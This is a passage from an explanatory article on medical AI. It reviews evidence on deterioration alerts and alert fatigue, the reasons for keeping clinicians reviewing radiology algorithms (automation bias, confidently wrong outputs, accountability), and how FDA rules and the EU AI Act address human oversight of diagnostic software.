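| One American academic hospital, 2021–2022 | Cohort of 9,938 patients, same Epic score | Risk of a team call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest 10.4 points lower |
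| 74 units in two health systems | Randomised by unit, about 60,000 admissions | Deaths 0.55% with the system, 0.95% without |

The first row comes from *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017). The second comes from *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), in which the alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to review the patient together. Its estimate applies to patients near the alert threshold. The 2024 study counted a call to the response team as a bad outcome, but the New Jersey system was meant to work by prompting more calls. A hospital with that kind of system could mistake a success for a failure if it counted calls as bad outcomes.

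The third row is the strongest evidence because units were randomly assigned to get the system. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the system's algorithm used nurses' real-time documentation. If nurses record more when a patient worries them, the algorithm may partly be passing one nurse's concern on to colleagues.

Direct alerts work only if the team can answer them. At Duke University Hospital, a deterioration tool sends one charge nurse 8.7 notifications a day, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. That is manageable for someone whose job is to respond. If five tools each sent as many, the nurse would get more than 40 a day, and the team would have alert fatigue instead of the ward staff.

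### Keeping a clinician on every decision

Even if separate roles gave better results on average, there are reasons to keep a clinician involved in each case, one being that people and software make different mistakes. In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%, and notes that the radiologist will find some the AI missed. If the radiologist finds half of those missed nodules, the two together find 97.5%. But the radiologist has to keep searching after the AI finds nothing, and readers of mammograms searched less carefully in that situation.

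Data from routine use give some idea of how often clinicians are right when they overrule the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* looked at patients in whom radiologists diagnosed a blood clot in the lungs although the AI had found none. Of the follow-up scans within 30 days, 54% showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but the figure doesn't show that the AI was right, because treatment can also clear a clot within weeks and doctors choose whom to scan again.

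Unusual patients are a stronger reason for caution. Dividing cases by the algorithm's confidence depends on it being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. If it is confidently wrong about a scan blurred by movement, or about a patient unlike any in its training data, the case won't be sent to a clinician. Suppose a hospital lets software settle 49,000 of its 100,000 yearly X-rays, and 0.2% of those results are wrong, or 98 errors. Radiologists who reread a random 5% of the automated cases would find about five of these errors a year, which might be too few to reveal the pattern if all 98 involved the same kind of patient.

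A clinician who sees the algorithm's output doesn't reliably catch such errors. When the algorithm was wildly wrong in the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw its prediction made much larger errors than they did without it. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors, cites research in which experts gave up correct judgments when the AI disagreed. This finding is as much a problem for the teammate model as for autonomy. An independent reading by someone who hasn't seen the output protects better, but it takes the time of a full reading.

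Accountability is the other main reason for keeping a doctor involved. A patient harmed by a diagnosis should be able to find out who made it and why, and a doctor can explain a decision, apologise and lose a licence. This is a reason to make a named person responsible for the system, but not necessarily to have that person approve every result. Medical laboratories release many routine blood results automatically, under rules that a laboratory director has approved and answers for. A doctor who signs 40 outputs an hour because the law requires a signature takes the blame for results they have little control over.

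MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, shows that a hospital can divide work between radiologists and an algorithm while still having a radiologist read every mammogram. The algorithm determined whether one radiologist or two would read each one.

### What US and EU rules require

Neither American nor European law requires a clinician to check every output of a diagnostic algorithm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what each device may do. Most diagnostic tools are approved only to support a clinician, but in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

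The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from FDA device regulation, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias as a reason for strictness, especially for urgent decisions, and considered the bias more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list of options. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this guidance to let some software give a single recommendation without FDA review if only one option is clinically appropriate.

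The experiments do little to support the earlier preference for lists. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often with the ranked list than with any other format. That was only one experiment, but a list alone evidently does not protect against this error.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats most diagnostic software as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls "automation bias"), disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

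These duties did not yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally applied them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. But existing law already limits full automation. The EU's data protection regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Europe's device rules still permit some full automation. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality.

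Article 14 requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, but the poor record of training suggests that awareness is among the weakest ways to correct it. A hospital could meet the requirement with a training course and an override button without ever measuring how often its staff accept wrong advice.
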